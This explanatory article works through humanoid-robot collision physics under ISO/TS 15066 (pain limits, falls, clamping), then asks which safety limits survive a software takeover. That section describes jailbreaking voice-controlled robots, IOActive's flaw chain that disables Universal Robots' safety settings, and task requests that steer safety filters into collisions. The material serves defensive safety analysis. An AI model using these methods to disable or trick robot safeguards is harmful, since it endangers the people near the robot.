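Many factory robot arms work beside people without a cage, so factories have long needed to know how much protection low speed and low weight give. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that limits how hard such an arm may strike or press each part of the body. ISO kept the same limits in its 2025 standard for factory robot systems, ISO 10218-2. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) derives the limits step by step and examines the assumptions behind them.

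ISO wrote the specification for factory robot arms, so applying it to a walking robot goes beyond its intended use, but the same physics applies to any collision.

### Two masses and a spring

In the model, the robot and the person are two masses that meet through a spring. The robot's effective mass, *m_R*, is the share of its mass that contributes to the collision at the point of contact. It may be a few kilograms when the robot's hand hits someone, and most of the robot's mass when its trunk does. The struck body part also has an effective mass, *m_H*, which is lower for an arm than for a chest because an arm swings away more easily. The spring represents skin, muscle and bone, and its stiffness, *k*, is the force needed to compress them by a given distance.

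Suppose that the robot arrives at speed *v* while the person stands still. The spring shortens until the robot and the body part are moving at the same speed. Total momentum stays constant, so this common speed is *m_R v* / (*m_R* + *m_H*). Together they now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the collision, and the difference has gone into compressing the tissue. This is the transferred energy:

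*E* = ½*μv*², where *μ* = *m_R* *m_H* / (*m_R* + *m_H*).

The reduced mass, *μ*, is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. A spring under a force *F* stores an energy of *F*²/(2*k*). Setting this equal to *E* at the highest force the body part may bear, *F_max*, gives the permitted speed:

*v_max* = *F_max* / √(*kμ*).

ISO's derivation assumes that the robot doesn't bounce off the person. Zanella and colleagues showed that the formula holds without this assumption, because the force peaks before any rebound begins. The speed *v* is the speed at which the robot and the person approach each other, so the formula also covers a person who walks into a parked robot.

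### The limits mark pain, not injury

The force limits come from research on when contact starts to hurt. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a rod slowly against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the load at which the pressure became painful. Zanella and colleagues name this study and earlier recommendations from German accident insurers as the two sources of the limits. *Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019) credits the Mainz team specifically with the pressure limits for slow contact, and describes most of the specification's values as provisional.

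People tolerate a short load better than a long one. The specification therefore doubles the limits for contact that lasts less than half a second, except on the skull, forehead and face.

Between 2015 and 2019, Behrens and Pliske struck volunteers with a pendulum that weighed up to 20 kg and swung at up to 1.25 m/s. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so that they couldn't tense their muscles in advance, and they said "stop" at the first slight pain. The project's doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle because a blow there might disturb nerves that control vital functions. Elsewhere on the body, the forces that caused pain were far below those that can cause severe injury.

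Zanella and colleagues treat pain as a cautious limit because they expect it to begin before mild injury does. Behrens and Elkmann (2019), in *From Head to Toe*, reported the opposite from a pilot study in which they struck volunteers' arms and hands until a bruise or swelling appeared. Injury began at lower forces and pressures than pain did, and magnetic resonance scans revealed damage that doctors missed by eye. These results were preliminary and came from groups of 14, four and three people. If they hold, a robot that stays within the pain limits could still leave bruises, though it would be very unlikely to break bones.

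The same pilot study shows that pain also depends on how concentrated the force is. One volunteer took a peak force of 928 newtons from a 16.5 kg mass moving at 1 m/s and rated the pain at three on a scale that normally runs to ten. Another took only 292 newtons at a similar speed, but over a much smaller area, and rated the pain at four.

### A blow to the chest

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists the specification's values for the chest: an effective mass of 40 kg, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and a sustained force limit of 140 newtons, roughly the weight of a 14 kg object. The limit for a brief blow is double that, 280 newtons, at which point the tissue has absorbed just under 1.6 joules (J). With these values fixed, the permitted speed depends only on the robot's effective mass.

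| Robot's effective mass | Reduced mass | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 kg | 24.0 kg | 0.36 m/s |
| 30 kg | 17.1 kg | 0.43 m/s |
| 15 kg | 10.9 kg | 0.54 m/s |
| 5 kg | 4.4 kg | 0.84 m/s |
| 1 kg | 0.98 kg | 1.79 m/s |

Cutting the robot's effective mass by three-quarters, from 60 kg to 15 kg, raises the permitted speed by only about half. At a fixed speed, the same cut reduces the transferred energy by 55%, while halving the speed reduces it by 75%, because the energy depends on the square of the speed. Reducing mass helps little while the robot is heavier than the chest, because the lighter body largely determines the reduced mass. Even an infinitely heavy robot could touch the chest at 0.28 m/s without exceeding the limit. Once the robot is much lighter than the body part, the reduced mass nearly equals the robot's own, so at a fixed speed the transferred energy falls almost in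 proportion to the robot's mass.

A heavy robot also keeps most of its speed after the first contact and pushes the person along, which the force limit doesn't account for. After hitting the chest of a free-standing person, a 4 kg machine moves along with the chest at 9% of the machine's original speed, a 57 kg robot at 59% and a two-tonne car at 98%. The person may then hit the floor, a wall or the wheels.

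### From the formula to real robots

In 2021, Tesla announced a weight of 57 kg and a walking speed of 8 km/h for its Optimus robot. A robot with those figures has about 140 J of kinetic energy. If all its weight takes part in a collision with someone's chest, the reduced mass is 23.5 kg and the transferred energy is about 58 J, or about 37 times the pain limit. To stay within the limit, the robot would have to slow to 1.3 km/h.

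Using the robot's whole weight gives an upper bound on the transferred energy, because in most collisions some joints give way or an arm or knee hits first. ISO's simple rule counts half the moving mass plus any load, which would lower the energy to about 41 J, still 26 times the limit. Zanella and colleagues note that this rule usually overstates an arm's effective mass but understates it in some postures.

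A multiple of the pain limit is a poor measure of how serious an injury would be. By the same formula, a person who walks into a wall at a brisk 1.7 m/s puts the same 58 J into their own chest. People do this by accident and usually get only bruises. The collision with the robot is more dangerous for someone with brittle bones, or for anyone it knocks over.

The results are very different for other kinds of robots at their typical weights and top speeds. The figures below again assume that the robot hits an adult's chest with its whole weight.

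| Robot | Weight and speed | Transferred energy |
|---|---|---|
| Household vacuum | 4 kg at 0.3 m/s | 0.2 J |
| Humanoid at 8 km/h | 57 kg at 2.2 m/s | 58 J |
| Small, fast humanoid | 35 kg at 4 m/s | 150 J |
| Consumer drone | 1 kg at 20 m/s | 195 J |
| Four-legged robot | 30 kg at 5 m/s | 215 J |
| Robotaxi | 2,000 kg at 30 m/s | 17,600 J |

The small humanoid weighs much less than the 57 kg robot but transfers more than twice as much energy because it runs faster. The drone is the lightest machine in the table, yet it transfers almost as much energy as the four-legged robot. In reality, a drone's plastic frame would break and absorb some of the energy. The spring model also no longer describes what happens to a body at car speeds. The vacuum cleaner, which would hit an ankle rather than a chest, is the only machine below the limit.

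Robots that work within these limits are slow, and a humanoid that always moved so slowly would be of little use. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) applied ISO's formula to two common factory arms striking the back of a hand, and got permitted speeds of 0.26 and 0.32 m/s. A robot that can't tell which body part it might hit has to assume it will hit the face. Zanella and colleagues calculated that this assumption limits a light research arm with an effective mass of about 5.5 kg to 0.15 m/s, or 0.10 m/s if the arm could also trap the person against something.

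### Blows to the head

A cap on walking speed doesn't slow a robot's arms. Even when the robot is standing still, a fist with an effective mass of 3 kg moving at 5 m/s delivers about 35 J to a person's chest. A punch to the forehead is worse because bone is stiff. For the forehead, ISO uses an effective mass of 4.4 kg, a stiffness of 150 newtons per millimetre and a limit of 130 newtons, which it does not double for brief impacts. The model gives a peak force of about 2,600 newtons for the same punch, 20 times the limit.

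Energy limits for the head are very low. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran a two-armed robot without a fence in a motor factory and checked its movements against limits of 1.60 J for the chest, 0.49 J for the hand and 0.11 J for the face. When people came near, the robot slowed to 70% of its normal speed, and its more energetic arm then carried at most 0.295 J. This was within the limits for the chest and hand but nearly three times the limit for the face, which the team considered out of the robot's reach. To meet the face limit, the robot would have had to slow to about 43% of its normal speed. Even 0.11 J may be too high, since ISO's values for the forehead work out at about 0.06 J and Zanella and colleagues treat the face as more sensitive than the forehead.

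Research on serious head injury predates collaborative robots and comes mostly from car safety. Zanella and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers loaded skull samples until they broke and calculated the energy absorbed. This energy varied less with the speed of loading than peak force did, which makes it an attractive measure. Other researchers found that the rate at which energy enters the head also matters, and proposed a measure called Head Impact Power to estimate the risk of concussion. The Fraunhofer pilot study on arms and hands also supported using power as a measure, because power per unit of area was the only measure of injury that didn't depend on the shape of the striking object.

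These data don't establish a reliable safe speed for a humanoid near somebody's head. They come from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, and give little evidence of when a mild injury begins in a living person. Nobody can predict the harm well in the wide range between the onset of pain and a broken skull.

A lawsuit against Figure AI, an American humanoid maker, concerns the upper end of that range. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He says that the company dismissed him that September, days after he had warned its chief executive, Brett Adcock, and its chief engineer that the robots could fracture a human skull, as Ngo (2025), in *Engineer says he was fired after warning Figure AI’s robot*,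 reported. He also says that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch gash into a steel refrigerator door. Figure replied that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that it would discredit his "falsehoods" in court, according to Thubron, in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*

Gruendel alleges that in impact tests, the Figure 02 robot moved at "super-human speed" and struck with impacts "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain", according to Futurism. The report doesn't specify the body part or the threshold. If he meant force on the forehead, the 3 kg fist at 5 m/s would match his figure, so the claim is physically plausible for a fast arm. That doesn't show that Figure's robot moved this way near people, or that such a blow would break a skull. Gruendel and Figure both have an interest in the outcome, and published measurements from the tests would be better evidence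 than either side's description.

### Falls

A cap on speed does not limit the energy released in a fall, because that energy comes from the robot's height. A robot of mass *m* whose centre of mass drops by a height *h* releases *mgh*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². For the 57 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor, this is about 500 J, more than three times its kinetic energy at full walking speed. If it were 1.7 m tall and fell stiffly, like a plank, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s.

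Only part of this energy would normally go into a person. The robot may crumple, hit furniture or land mostly on the floor, and someone who is standing can be pushed aside. Someone lying on the floor can't be, so their body can absorb far more of the energy. Reducing the robot's weight or height helps more in a fall than in a walking collision. A 35 kg robot with its centre of mass at 0.7 m releases about 240 J, less than half as much.

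Falls are also among the most common recorded dangers. In *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, Wen (2026) collected 126 hazardous events involving humanoids from research papers, industrial reports and online videos. Falls onto a person were the largest group (14.3%), followed by strikes from an arm or the trunk (11.9%) and crushing or pinching while a robot handed something over (9.5%). These figures reflect what people chose to study or film, so they aren't injury rates. Wen also found that in about 73% of cases, two or more warning signs, such as a slipping foot and a sudden twist of the trunk, overlapped within about 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, so a bystander who noticed the first sign would have little time to step away.

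In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much padding reduces the pressure of a humanoid robot's impacts. They covered a 42 kg robot from EngineAI, where some of them work, with a material that is soft in ordinary use and stiffens on impact. When they pushed the robot over onto pressure-sensitive film, the padding cut the peak pressure on the floor from 122.8 to 71.6 megapascals, or about 42%. When the robot's arm struck a punching bag, the padding cut the peak pressure from 19.4 to 8.0 megapascals, or 59%.

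These are large reductions, but the padded arm was still far from painless. Eight megapascals is 800 newtons per square centimetre. The Mainz volunteers' limit at the breastbone was 120 newtons per square centimetre, which the specification doubles to 240 for a brief blow. The comparison is rough, because the arm hit a punching bag rather than a chest and the film recorded peaks on very small spots. Still, the comparison suggests that padding makes a blow less severe but doesn't make a fast arm safe.

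A robot can also learn to fall more gently. *SafeFall* (2025) simulated more than 5,000 falls and trained a humanoid to pull in its legs, lower its hips and land on sturdier parts, which reduced the peak contact force by 68.3%. But the training was meant to protect the robot's own head and hands, and an arm thrown out to break its fall could hit someone. The technique also needs working motors, so it wouldn't help if the robot lost power.

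### Clamping, tools and loads

The collision formula assumes that the body part can move away. If the robot clamps it against a wall, the floor or another part of the machine, the body part's mass, *m_H*, is effectively infinite, and the reduced mass equals the robot's full effective mass. Under the sustained force limit of 140 newtons, the 57 kg robot could then approach a trapped chest at no more than 0.12 m/s. ISO lowers the force limit for clamping but leaves the masses unchanged, which gives a speed limit of 0.18 m/s. Zanella and colleagues argue that ISO's method therefore underestimates the risk to a trapped person.

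After the first contact, a robot's speed hardly matters, because a joint can press hard without visibly moving. A joint that turns with a torque of 100 newton-metres, for example, presses with 250 newtons at the end of a 40 cm lever. If a designer halves the joint's speed by fitting a lower gear to the same motor, the joint will push about twice as hard, so the robot does less harm when it hits someone but can do more when it traps them. To limit both kinds of harm, the designer needs a weaker motor.

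A robot's weight alone can also exceed the limit for sustained force, even when the robot is switched off. A 57 kg robot lying on someone's chest presses with up to 560 newtons, four times that limit. The 90 kg Yarbo mower that pinned Hollister in Makris's demonstration weighs about 880 newtons, although the ground supported part of that weight.

The model does not cover tools. A robot holding a kitchen knife can injure someone at any speed, because a small force is enough to cut. Ten newtons, the weight of a litre of water, produces 1,000 newtons per square centimetre on a tip of one square millimetre. Behrens and Elkmann note that ISO/TS 15066 permits no contact with sharp parts for this reason.

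Heat doesn't depend on speed either. Kim and colleagues tested a robot with a soldering iron on one arm. Their energy check covered only blunt contact, so an arm that passes it can still burn someone. Similarly, a household robot carrying a pan of hot oil could do more damage by tipping the pan than by bumping into someone.

A load makes a robot hit harder, and ISO's rule accounts for this by adding the load's whole weight to the robot's effective mass. The load can also fall, and a 20 kg box dropped from one metre releases about 200 J, more than the kinetic energy of the 57 kg robot at 8 km/h.

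### Could people outrun or overpower a slow robot?

Musk promised that people could outrun Optimus and probably overpower it, but this safeguard relies on the person to escape. Safety engineers normally rely more on the machine's design. ISO's draft standard *Safety of machinery* (2018) describes a design as inherently safe when limits on force, mass or speed keep the contact itself from being dangerous, so the person doesn't have to react.

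A healthy adult with room to run can outrun a robot limited to 8 km/h. The robot moves at 2.2 m/s, and most healthy adults can run at 4 m/s or more for long enough to leave a building. But an adult walking away at a typical 1.4 m/s with a two-metre head start would be caught in about two and a half seconds. If the robot starts only one metre away, as it would when helping in a kitchen, it arrives in less than half a second, before most people have turned round.

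Many frail people walk at about 0.8 m/s and cannot run. The robot would have to move slower than 3 km/h for them to stay ahead of it. Even at that speed, the 57 kg robot would transfer about 7.5 J to a person's chest, nearly five times the pain limit, and the resulting fall might hurt someone with poor balance more than the blow itself.

Overpowering a robot depends partly on weight, because a heavier body can push harder before its feet slip. With ordinary shoes on a dry floor, a 75 kg adult can push with roughly 440 newtons before slipping, and a 57 kg robot with similar soles can manage about 335. The adult should win a shoving match if the robot isn't holding on to them. A 20 kg child could push with only about 120 newtons and would lose. Toppling the robot takes less force than pushing it back, but all 57 kg could fall on the person who pulls it over.

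Children are also the group that the collision limits cover least well. The Mainz volunteers were all healthy adults, and the Fraunhofer pendulum could reach every body part only on people between 1.65 and 2.10 m tall. If the 57 kg robot walked into a 15 kg child, the model would give a transferred energy of about 29 J, half the figure for an adult, because the child is lighter. But the child would be thrown forward at about 1.8 m/s, compared with 1.3 m/s for an adult, and the robot's swinging hands might be level with the child's head.

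A robot moving at 0.1 m/s, slow enough to meet the strictest factory limits, crosses a five-metre bedroom in 50 seconds. A sleeping person cannot run away or push it off, so its weight, its grip or whatever it is carrying would matter far more than its speed.

Several robots at once undermine the promise even for a fit adult. Three 57 kg robots can together push with about 1,000 newtons, more than twice what the adult can, and two standing side by side can block a corridor. Running is also risky, because the energy transferred in a collision depends on the square of the closing speed between person and robot. Someone who runs from one robot at 4 m/s and meets another coming round a corner at 2.2 m/s collides with it at 6.2 m/s. The collision transfers about 455 J, nearly eight times as much as if the person had stood still.

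## Which limits still hold once an attacker controls the software?

The walking speed of 8 km/h that Tesla announced for Optimus protects people from a hijacker only if the hijacker can't raise it. What matters about a limit is therefore how hard it is to remove. From easiest to hardest, an attacker may have to:

1. Ask the AI model differently. Zhang and colleagues got voice-controlled robots to break their safety rules just by talking to them.
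2. Change a setting. On the factory arms of the Danish maker Universal Robots, the speed limit was an entry in a file.
3. Replace the firmware. Makris says an attacker could reprogram Yarbo's robot mower to start its blades.
4. Defeat a separate safety controller, a second computer that checks speed or force and can cut power to the motors. Musk has proposed a stop chip along these lines for Optimus.
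5. Alter the hardware. The home humanoid described in 1X's *NEO* weighs 30 kg, and no command can make it heavier.

An attacker who controls a manufacturer's servers and signing key can change the instructions, settings and firmware of a whole fleet almost as easily as those of one robot. A separate safety controller protects the fleet only if it rejects changes sent over the network. Somebody has to open up each robot to change its hardware, even if the attacker is the company's own chief executive. The company can put stronger motors in next year's model, but it can't install them remotely in robots it has already sold.

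The order assumes competent design, unlike that of Yarbo's emergency stop, which a command could reportedly release.

### The factory arms that lost their safety settings

The company that installs one of Universal Robots' uncaged arms sets the arm's safety limits, including caps on speed, force and momentum. The installer can also define safety planes, which are invisible walls the arm must not cross. A password is supposed to keep ordinary users from changing these settings.

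In 2017 the security company IOActive showed that an intruder on the same network could remove these protections from three models, the UR3, UR5 and UR10. The intruder could combine six flaws to gain root access, change the safety limits, and disable the safety planes, emergency buttons and sensors. The altered settings would also pass a check that installers commonly use to detect tampering. The intruder could then swing the arm at any chosen speed.

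IOActive ran the demonstration in the maker's simulator, using the control program from a real robot. This is good evidence about the software, but it doesn't show what a physical arm would have done to somebody nearby. IOActive relied on research at the École de technologie supérieure in Montreal for its warning that even a slow-moving UR5 has more than enough force to fracture a skull. A slow blow carries little energy, so a slow arm would most likely have to clamp the head against something to cause a fracture.

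IOActive had reported the flaws in January 2017, and they were still unpatched when it published its findings. On Universal Robots' newer arms, administrators can switch off network services that the robot doesn't need, and these services are off by default. ISO also added cybersecurity requirements to its main standard for factory robots, ISO 10218, in the 2025 revision. Both changes make the safety settings harder to reach from a network, but those settings still aren't physical limits, so an intruder who found another way to rewrite them could raise the caps.

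A stronger design would accept new limits only while somebody at the robot turns a key or holds down a button. This would make it harder for an attacker to change the limits on many robots at once, but installers would also lose the convenience of adjusting a hundred arms from one desk.

### Filters that check each movement

Many humanoids need to move among people and furniture whose positions their makers can't predict, so a fixed speed cap isn't enough. A safety filter is software that checks each planned movement and alters it if necessary to avoid a collision. It sits between the motors and the program that plans the movements. The filter leaves the plan unchanged while every part of the robot is far enough from obstacles. When a part gets too close, the filter looks for the movement that differs least from the plan but still takes the robot out of danger at a required rate, called the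 escape rate.

An attacker with root access can switch the filter off, but some attacks don't need root access. In October, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) reported in *Not an Accident* that they had led all seven filters they tested into collisions, using only task requests that an ordinary user could make. In each case the robot could safely do both its original task and the attacker's extra task. It collided when it returned to the original task, because the extra task had left it in a bad position or moving in a bad way.

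The filters failed partly because they choose only the next movement, without checking whether a safe one will still exist a moment later. Suppose that a simple filter acts when a hand is 10 cm from an obstacle, and that the arm can slow down by at most 10 m/s every second. The hand's stopping distance is

*d* = *v*²/(2*a*),

where *v* is its speed and *a* is the rate at which it slows. At 1 m/s the hand needs 5 cm and stops in time. At 2 m/s it needs 20 cm, so it will hit the obstacle whatever the filter does next. The filter needed to act earlier, when the hand was still at what looked like a safe distance.

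Some filters in the study account for the speed of approach as well as the distance. But their measure of danger can improve because the arm is braking, even while the gap is still closing. In one case that Bao and colleagues examined closely, the filter detected the obstacle and steered the arm away, but the arm was moving too fast to turn in time.

Raising the escape rate fixed that case, but raising it further made the robot fail again because the filter then required a movement that the motors couldn't produce. The part of the arm nearest the obstacle had changed from the wrist to the elbow, and different parts of an arm can't all move away equally fast. The safe range of settings was narrow and would be different for another task or room.

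Bao and colleagues then repeated one attack per filter on a real Unitree G1, and all seven worked. These tests used only the robot's upper body and a single fixed obstacle. The team avoided more ambitious tests partly because a collision could have ruined a $50,000 robot. The attacker also had to know which filter the robot used, how it was set, where the obstacles were and what the robot was about to do. An attacker could learn the first two by buying the same model. In the simplest simulations, the researchers also chose where to put the obstacle, which a hospital visitor usually couldn't do unnoticed.

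So the study proves that the weakness is real, but Bao and colleagues don't know how often it would occur in an ordinary building, and they didn't measure injuries. Their example of a likely target is a hospital robot that takes requests from several people. While it is bringing medicine to one patient, a visitor asks it to fetch a glass of water on the way. The request doesn't look like an attack, and investigators might blame the resulting collision on a fault.

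The hospital could reduce the danger by not letting anyone add a task to a schedule the robot has already begun, though this would be less convenient. A more complete solution would be a filter that checks further ahead and guarantees that a safe movement will still be available later. Building one for humanoids, with their many joints, is still an open research problem.

### A second computer that can cut the power

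A separate safety controller can be much simpler than a filter. It only needs to detect that a joint is moving too fast or pushing too hard and cut the power, not find a better movement. A simple program is easier to check, and it rarely needs an update.

The controller has to work independently of the main computer, though. If it gets its speed readings from the main computer, an attacker can send it false ones, so it needs its own sensors or at least a direct connection to them. It also needs its own switch between the battery and the motors, and its limits have to be stored where the main computer can't write to them.

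Factory robots already have to meet strict reliability rules for such functions. ISO 10218 generally requires the most critical ones to reach "performance level d", according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE (Prather and Keller, 2025). At that level, dangerous failures are expected less than once per million hours, or about 114 years, of continuous use.

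But that figure covers only faults that occur by chance. Two robots are unlikely to suffer the same rare component failure at the same time, but an attacker who finds a flaw in the controller can use it on every robot of that model at once. A maker can therefore truthfully advertise a low failure rate even if anyone on the network can reprogram the controller.

### What a light, yielding body costs

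NEO is one of the best examples of a humanoid whose makers have tried to build safety into its body. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* still listed it at 168 cm and 30 kg in November 2026. Prather and Keller put the average weight of current humanoids at 66 kg, more than twice NEO's, and name 1X, which makes NEO, as one of only two makers that don't cover their robots in metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic.

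*For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) describes a robot that moves slowly. The robot is light, but its specifications allow much higher speeds.

| NEO's specification | Value | After a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 30 kg | Unchanged |
| Walking speed | 1.4 m/s | Could rise to running speed |
| Top running speed | 6.2 m/s | Probably near the physical limit |
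| Top hand speed | 8.0 m/s | Probably near the physical limit |
| Load per arm | 8 kg | Could be higher for short periods |
| Running time | 4 hours | Shorter under hard use |

At 6.2 m/s, NEO would outrun most adults. A hijacker who made it run instead of walk would raise the collision energy about 20-fold. In the chest model used for the other robots, with its whole weight behind the blow, NEO would transfer about 330 J at full speed, compared with 58 J for the 57 kg robot at 8 km/h. Light weight still helps, since a 66 kg robot would do more damage at the same speed, but it can't make up for a speed limit that exists only in software.

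1X also reports a Head Injury Criterion below 250 for NEO. Car engineers calculate this score from how sharply a crash-test dummy's head accelerates, and US rules for cars allow up to 700. The figure is encouraging, but 1X doesn't state how fast the robot was moving in the test. If NEO was moving at its normal speed, the score would be a poor guide to the harm a hijacked one could do.

#### Motors and gears

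Most electric motors spin fast but can't turn a heavy load, so designers add gears that trade speed for turning force. Gears also increase the energy in a collision, because the motor spins faster than the part it drives. *Motor Physics* (2024), a blog post by a 1X employee, calculates that a 3 kg wheel striking a fixed block carries 3 J of energy. If half of that mass instead spins ten times as fast behind a 10:1 gear, the total is about 150 J, although the part that strikes the block moves at the same speed.

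The example exaggerates the effect, because a real motor's spinning part is much smaller than the arm it moves. But the energy in that part does grow with the square of the gear ratio. In a joint that turns at 5 radians per second (a little under one turn a second), a more realistic spinning part, with a mass of 0.2 kg and a radius of 2.5 cm, stores less than 0.1 J with a 10:1 gear. With a 100:1 gear, that rises to about 8 J, which is enough to matter in a blow to the head.

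1X therefore uses unusually strong motors with little gearing, which it says keeps the joints light and low in inertia. But low gearing makes lifting harder. To hold an 8 kg load at the end of a 60 cm arm, a joint must produce about 47 newton-metres of turning force, before counting the weight of the arm. The motor has to supply roughly 0.5 newton-metres with a 100:1 gear, but almost 5 with a 10:1 gear. In a given motor, ten times the turning force produces about a hundred times the heat in the windings. The designer has to fit a better or bigger motor, or accept that the robot can't hold heavy things for long, and the extra heat uses battery energy.

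Low gearing softens a blow but doesn't limit how hard the robot can push afterwards. 1X says NEO can lift 70 kg, which takes nearly 700 newtons, about five times the factory limit for sustained force on the chest. NEO presumably uses its whole body for that lift, since each arm is rated for only 8 kg, or about 80 newtons. But the arms can exceed that rating. 1X expects the tendon drives that move the joints to survive 100,000 cycles at three times their normal load, and a hijacker wouldn't care about wearing them out.

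Weaker motors would limit a robot's force even if an attacker controlled its software. They are practical in the arms of a robot that only folds laundry, but much less so in the legs, which have to carry the whole body and catch it when it stumbles.

#### Joints that give way

NEO's joints also move easily when pushed from outside, a property called backdrivability. This protects someone who bumps into a relaxed arm. But when the motors have power, software controls how strongly they resist, so an attacker can make the same arm resist with up to the motors' full strength.

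An attacker can't use software to override a slipping clutch, because it is a mechanical part that lets go when the force on a joint passes a set level. If the clutch in a shoulder slips at 20 newton-metres, a hand 40 cm away can press with no more than 50 newtons. The same arm will drop anything heavier than about 5 kg held at that distance, possibly on someone's foot. A clutch in a knee or ankle is riskier still, because the robot could collapse when the clutch slips.

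#### Weight, padding and batteries

A light robot is also easier to push over, and a load upsets its balance more. NEO can carry 25 kg, almost its own weight, so it would fall with nearly twice the weight when fully loaded. It nearly fell while closing a dishwasher in an early press test, according to SMARTmania. A person was steering it remotely, so its weight may have had little to do with the near-fall.

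The soft polymer lattice around NEO's body spreads a blow over a larger area, and joint covers keep fingers from getting caught. Neither depends on software. But padding adds weight and traps heat from the motors, which shortens the time the robot can work hard. It also helps least on the hands, where a thick layer would make it difficult to pick up a cup.

A small battery is the weakest of these limits. NEO's battery holds 842 watt-hours, or about 3 million joules, and a single violent blow uses a few hundred joules at most. Halving the battery would cut the working time from four hours to two, but the robot would be no safer in its first minute. NEO can also plug itself in, and six minutes of charging gives it another hour. A smaller battery makes the robot lighter, which is probably the better reason to fit one.

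Physical limits can't stop a robot from picking up something dangerous. 1X blocks the first NEOs from cooking, which keeps them away from hot pans and probably from some knives. But the block is in software, so a hijacker might remove it.

### Stop buttons and chips that no update can change

A person standing next to a dangerous robot needs a way to stop it that doesn't depend on the software the attacker controls. Musk has proposed such devices for both Tesla's cars and its humanoid robots. In 2017 he wanted an override button in every car, but in a Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, the button could do little more than stop the car.

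In 2022, Elon Musk suggested giving Optimus "a localized rom chip" that "cannot be updated over the air", according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk on Optimus humanoid robot production and price*. The contents of ROM, or read-only memory, are fixed when the chip is made. With this chip, the robot would stop if anyone said "stop stop stop".

The idea is good, but the chip's wiring matters more than its memory. The chip would need its own microphone and its own switch for the motor power. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the main computer could keep sound from reaching the chip or ignore its requests to stop the robot.

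A voice command also has drawbacks that a button doesn't. The chip has to recognise the command from a frightened child, in a strong accent or shouted over a vacuum cleaner, and the only way to improve it later is to replace it. Since it must respond to anyone, it will respond to pranksters and perhaps to a television. If someone said the command in a popular broadcast, thousands of robots could stop at once, some of them while carrying something hot or helping someone down the stairs.

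In September 2023 Musk said that owners would be able to pause or switch off Optimus with a remote control or a phone, and a Tesla video showed a red button on the back of the robot's neck, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla shares Optimus robot's AI progress* (2023). The phone may be useless after a takeover, because its command normally passes through software on the robot and perhaps through the maker's servers. The neck button could be much better, provided it physically breaks the circuit, but it would still be hard to reach on a robot that is facing you, and a small child couldn't reach it at all.

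Teslarati's October 2026 article *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* describes the first production-quality robots but doesn't mention the stop chip. Tesla plans to start delivering Optimus to other companies at the end of 2027, so it has time to include one. Adding one later would mean opening up every robot.

### Why cutting the power can make things worse

When a factory arm loses power, its brakes lock and it stays where it is, but an actively balanced robot tends to fall. Prather and Keller point out that even locking every joint may not help, because the robot often freezes in a pose it can't hold without constant small corrections. From a slight lean, a robot as tall as an adult reaches the floor in little more than a second. Prather and Keller warn that a machine of over 60 kg could trap a toddler, a pet or an elderly person underneath.

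Such falls happen without any attacker. An Optimus toppled backwards at an event in Miami in December 2025, raising doubts about how autonomous the robots were (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*). The cause of the fall is unconfirmed.

Yielding joints make this problem harder. A robot with high gearing tends to sink slowly when it loses power, because its gears resist being turned from outside, while one with low gearing is more likely to go limp. The low gearing that softens NEO's blows may therefore make it collapse faster, although its low weight makes the collapse less dangerous.

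Designers can instead have the robot squat, kneel or sit before the power goes off. This takes a few seconds, during which its motors and balance sensors must keep working. The robot may also have to step sideways or throw out an arm to stay upright, and Prather and Keller note that these movements can create new hazards. Bao and colleagues raise a similar concern about robots that always return to one fixed recovery pose, because a person or a table may be in the way.

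If the main computer controls the descent, a hijacker can skip it and keep the robot moving for those few seconds until the power is cut. At top speed, NEO could cover almost 19 metres during a three-second delay. It is safer for a separate controller to take over the motors as soon as somebody presses the button, lower the robot using a program stored on that controller, and cut the power after a fixed time whether or not the descent has worked.

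That controller would no longer be simple, because to lower a humanoid safely it has to sense how the body is moving, predict where it will go and coordinate many joints, which is much of what the main computer does. When Prather and Keller wrote, no standard test could measure how reliably a robot did this, and an ISO group had only begun work on a safety standard for actively balanced industrial robots. Storing the program in memory that nobody can change would prevent attackers from altering it, but any mistake in it would also remain for the life of the robot.

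A wheeled base avoids most of the difficulty. If the base is wide and heavy enough, a robot with a humanoid upper body stays upright when the power fails, so its stop button can simply break the circuit. However, the robot can't climb stairs, and some of the weight that keeps it steady adds to the force of a collision.

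## What limits on speed, weight and use are in force?

When Elon Musk announced Tesla's humanoid robot in August 2021, he said Tesla was designing it "at a mechanical level, at a physical level" so that people could run away from it and most likely overpower it, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk’s building Tesla Bots now, but don’t panic*. CarsGuide reported that the robot would stand 172 cm tall, weigh 57 kg, move at up to 8 km/h, carry 20 kg and lift 68 kg.

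A mechanical speed limit is hard to build into legs. When a robot walks, each foot stays still on the floor while the body passes over it, then swings forward past the body. The leg therefore has to swing faster than the robot travels, and faster still to recover from a stumble. Gears that held the legs to a walking pace would leave the robot unable to stop itself from falling. Legs quick enough for balance can probably also carry the robot faster than 8 km/h, so Tesla would have had to set at least part of the limit in software.

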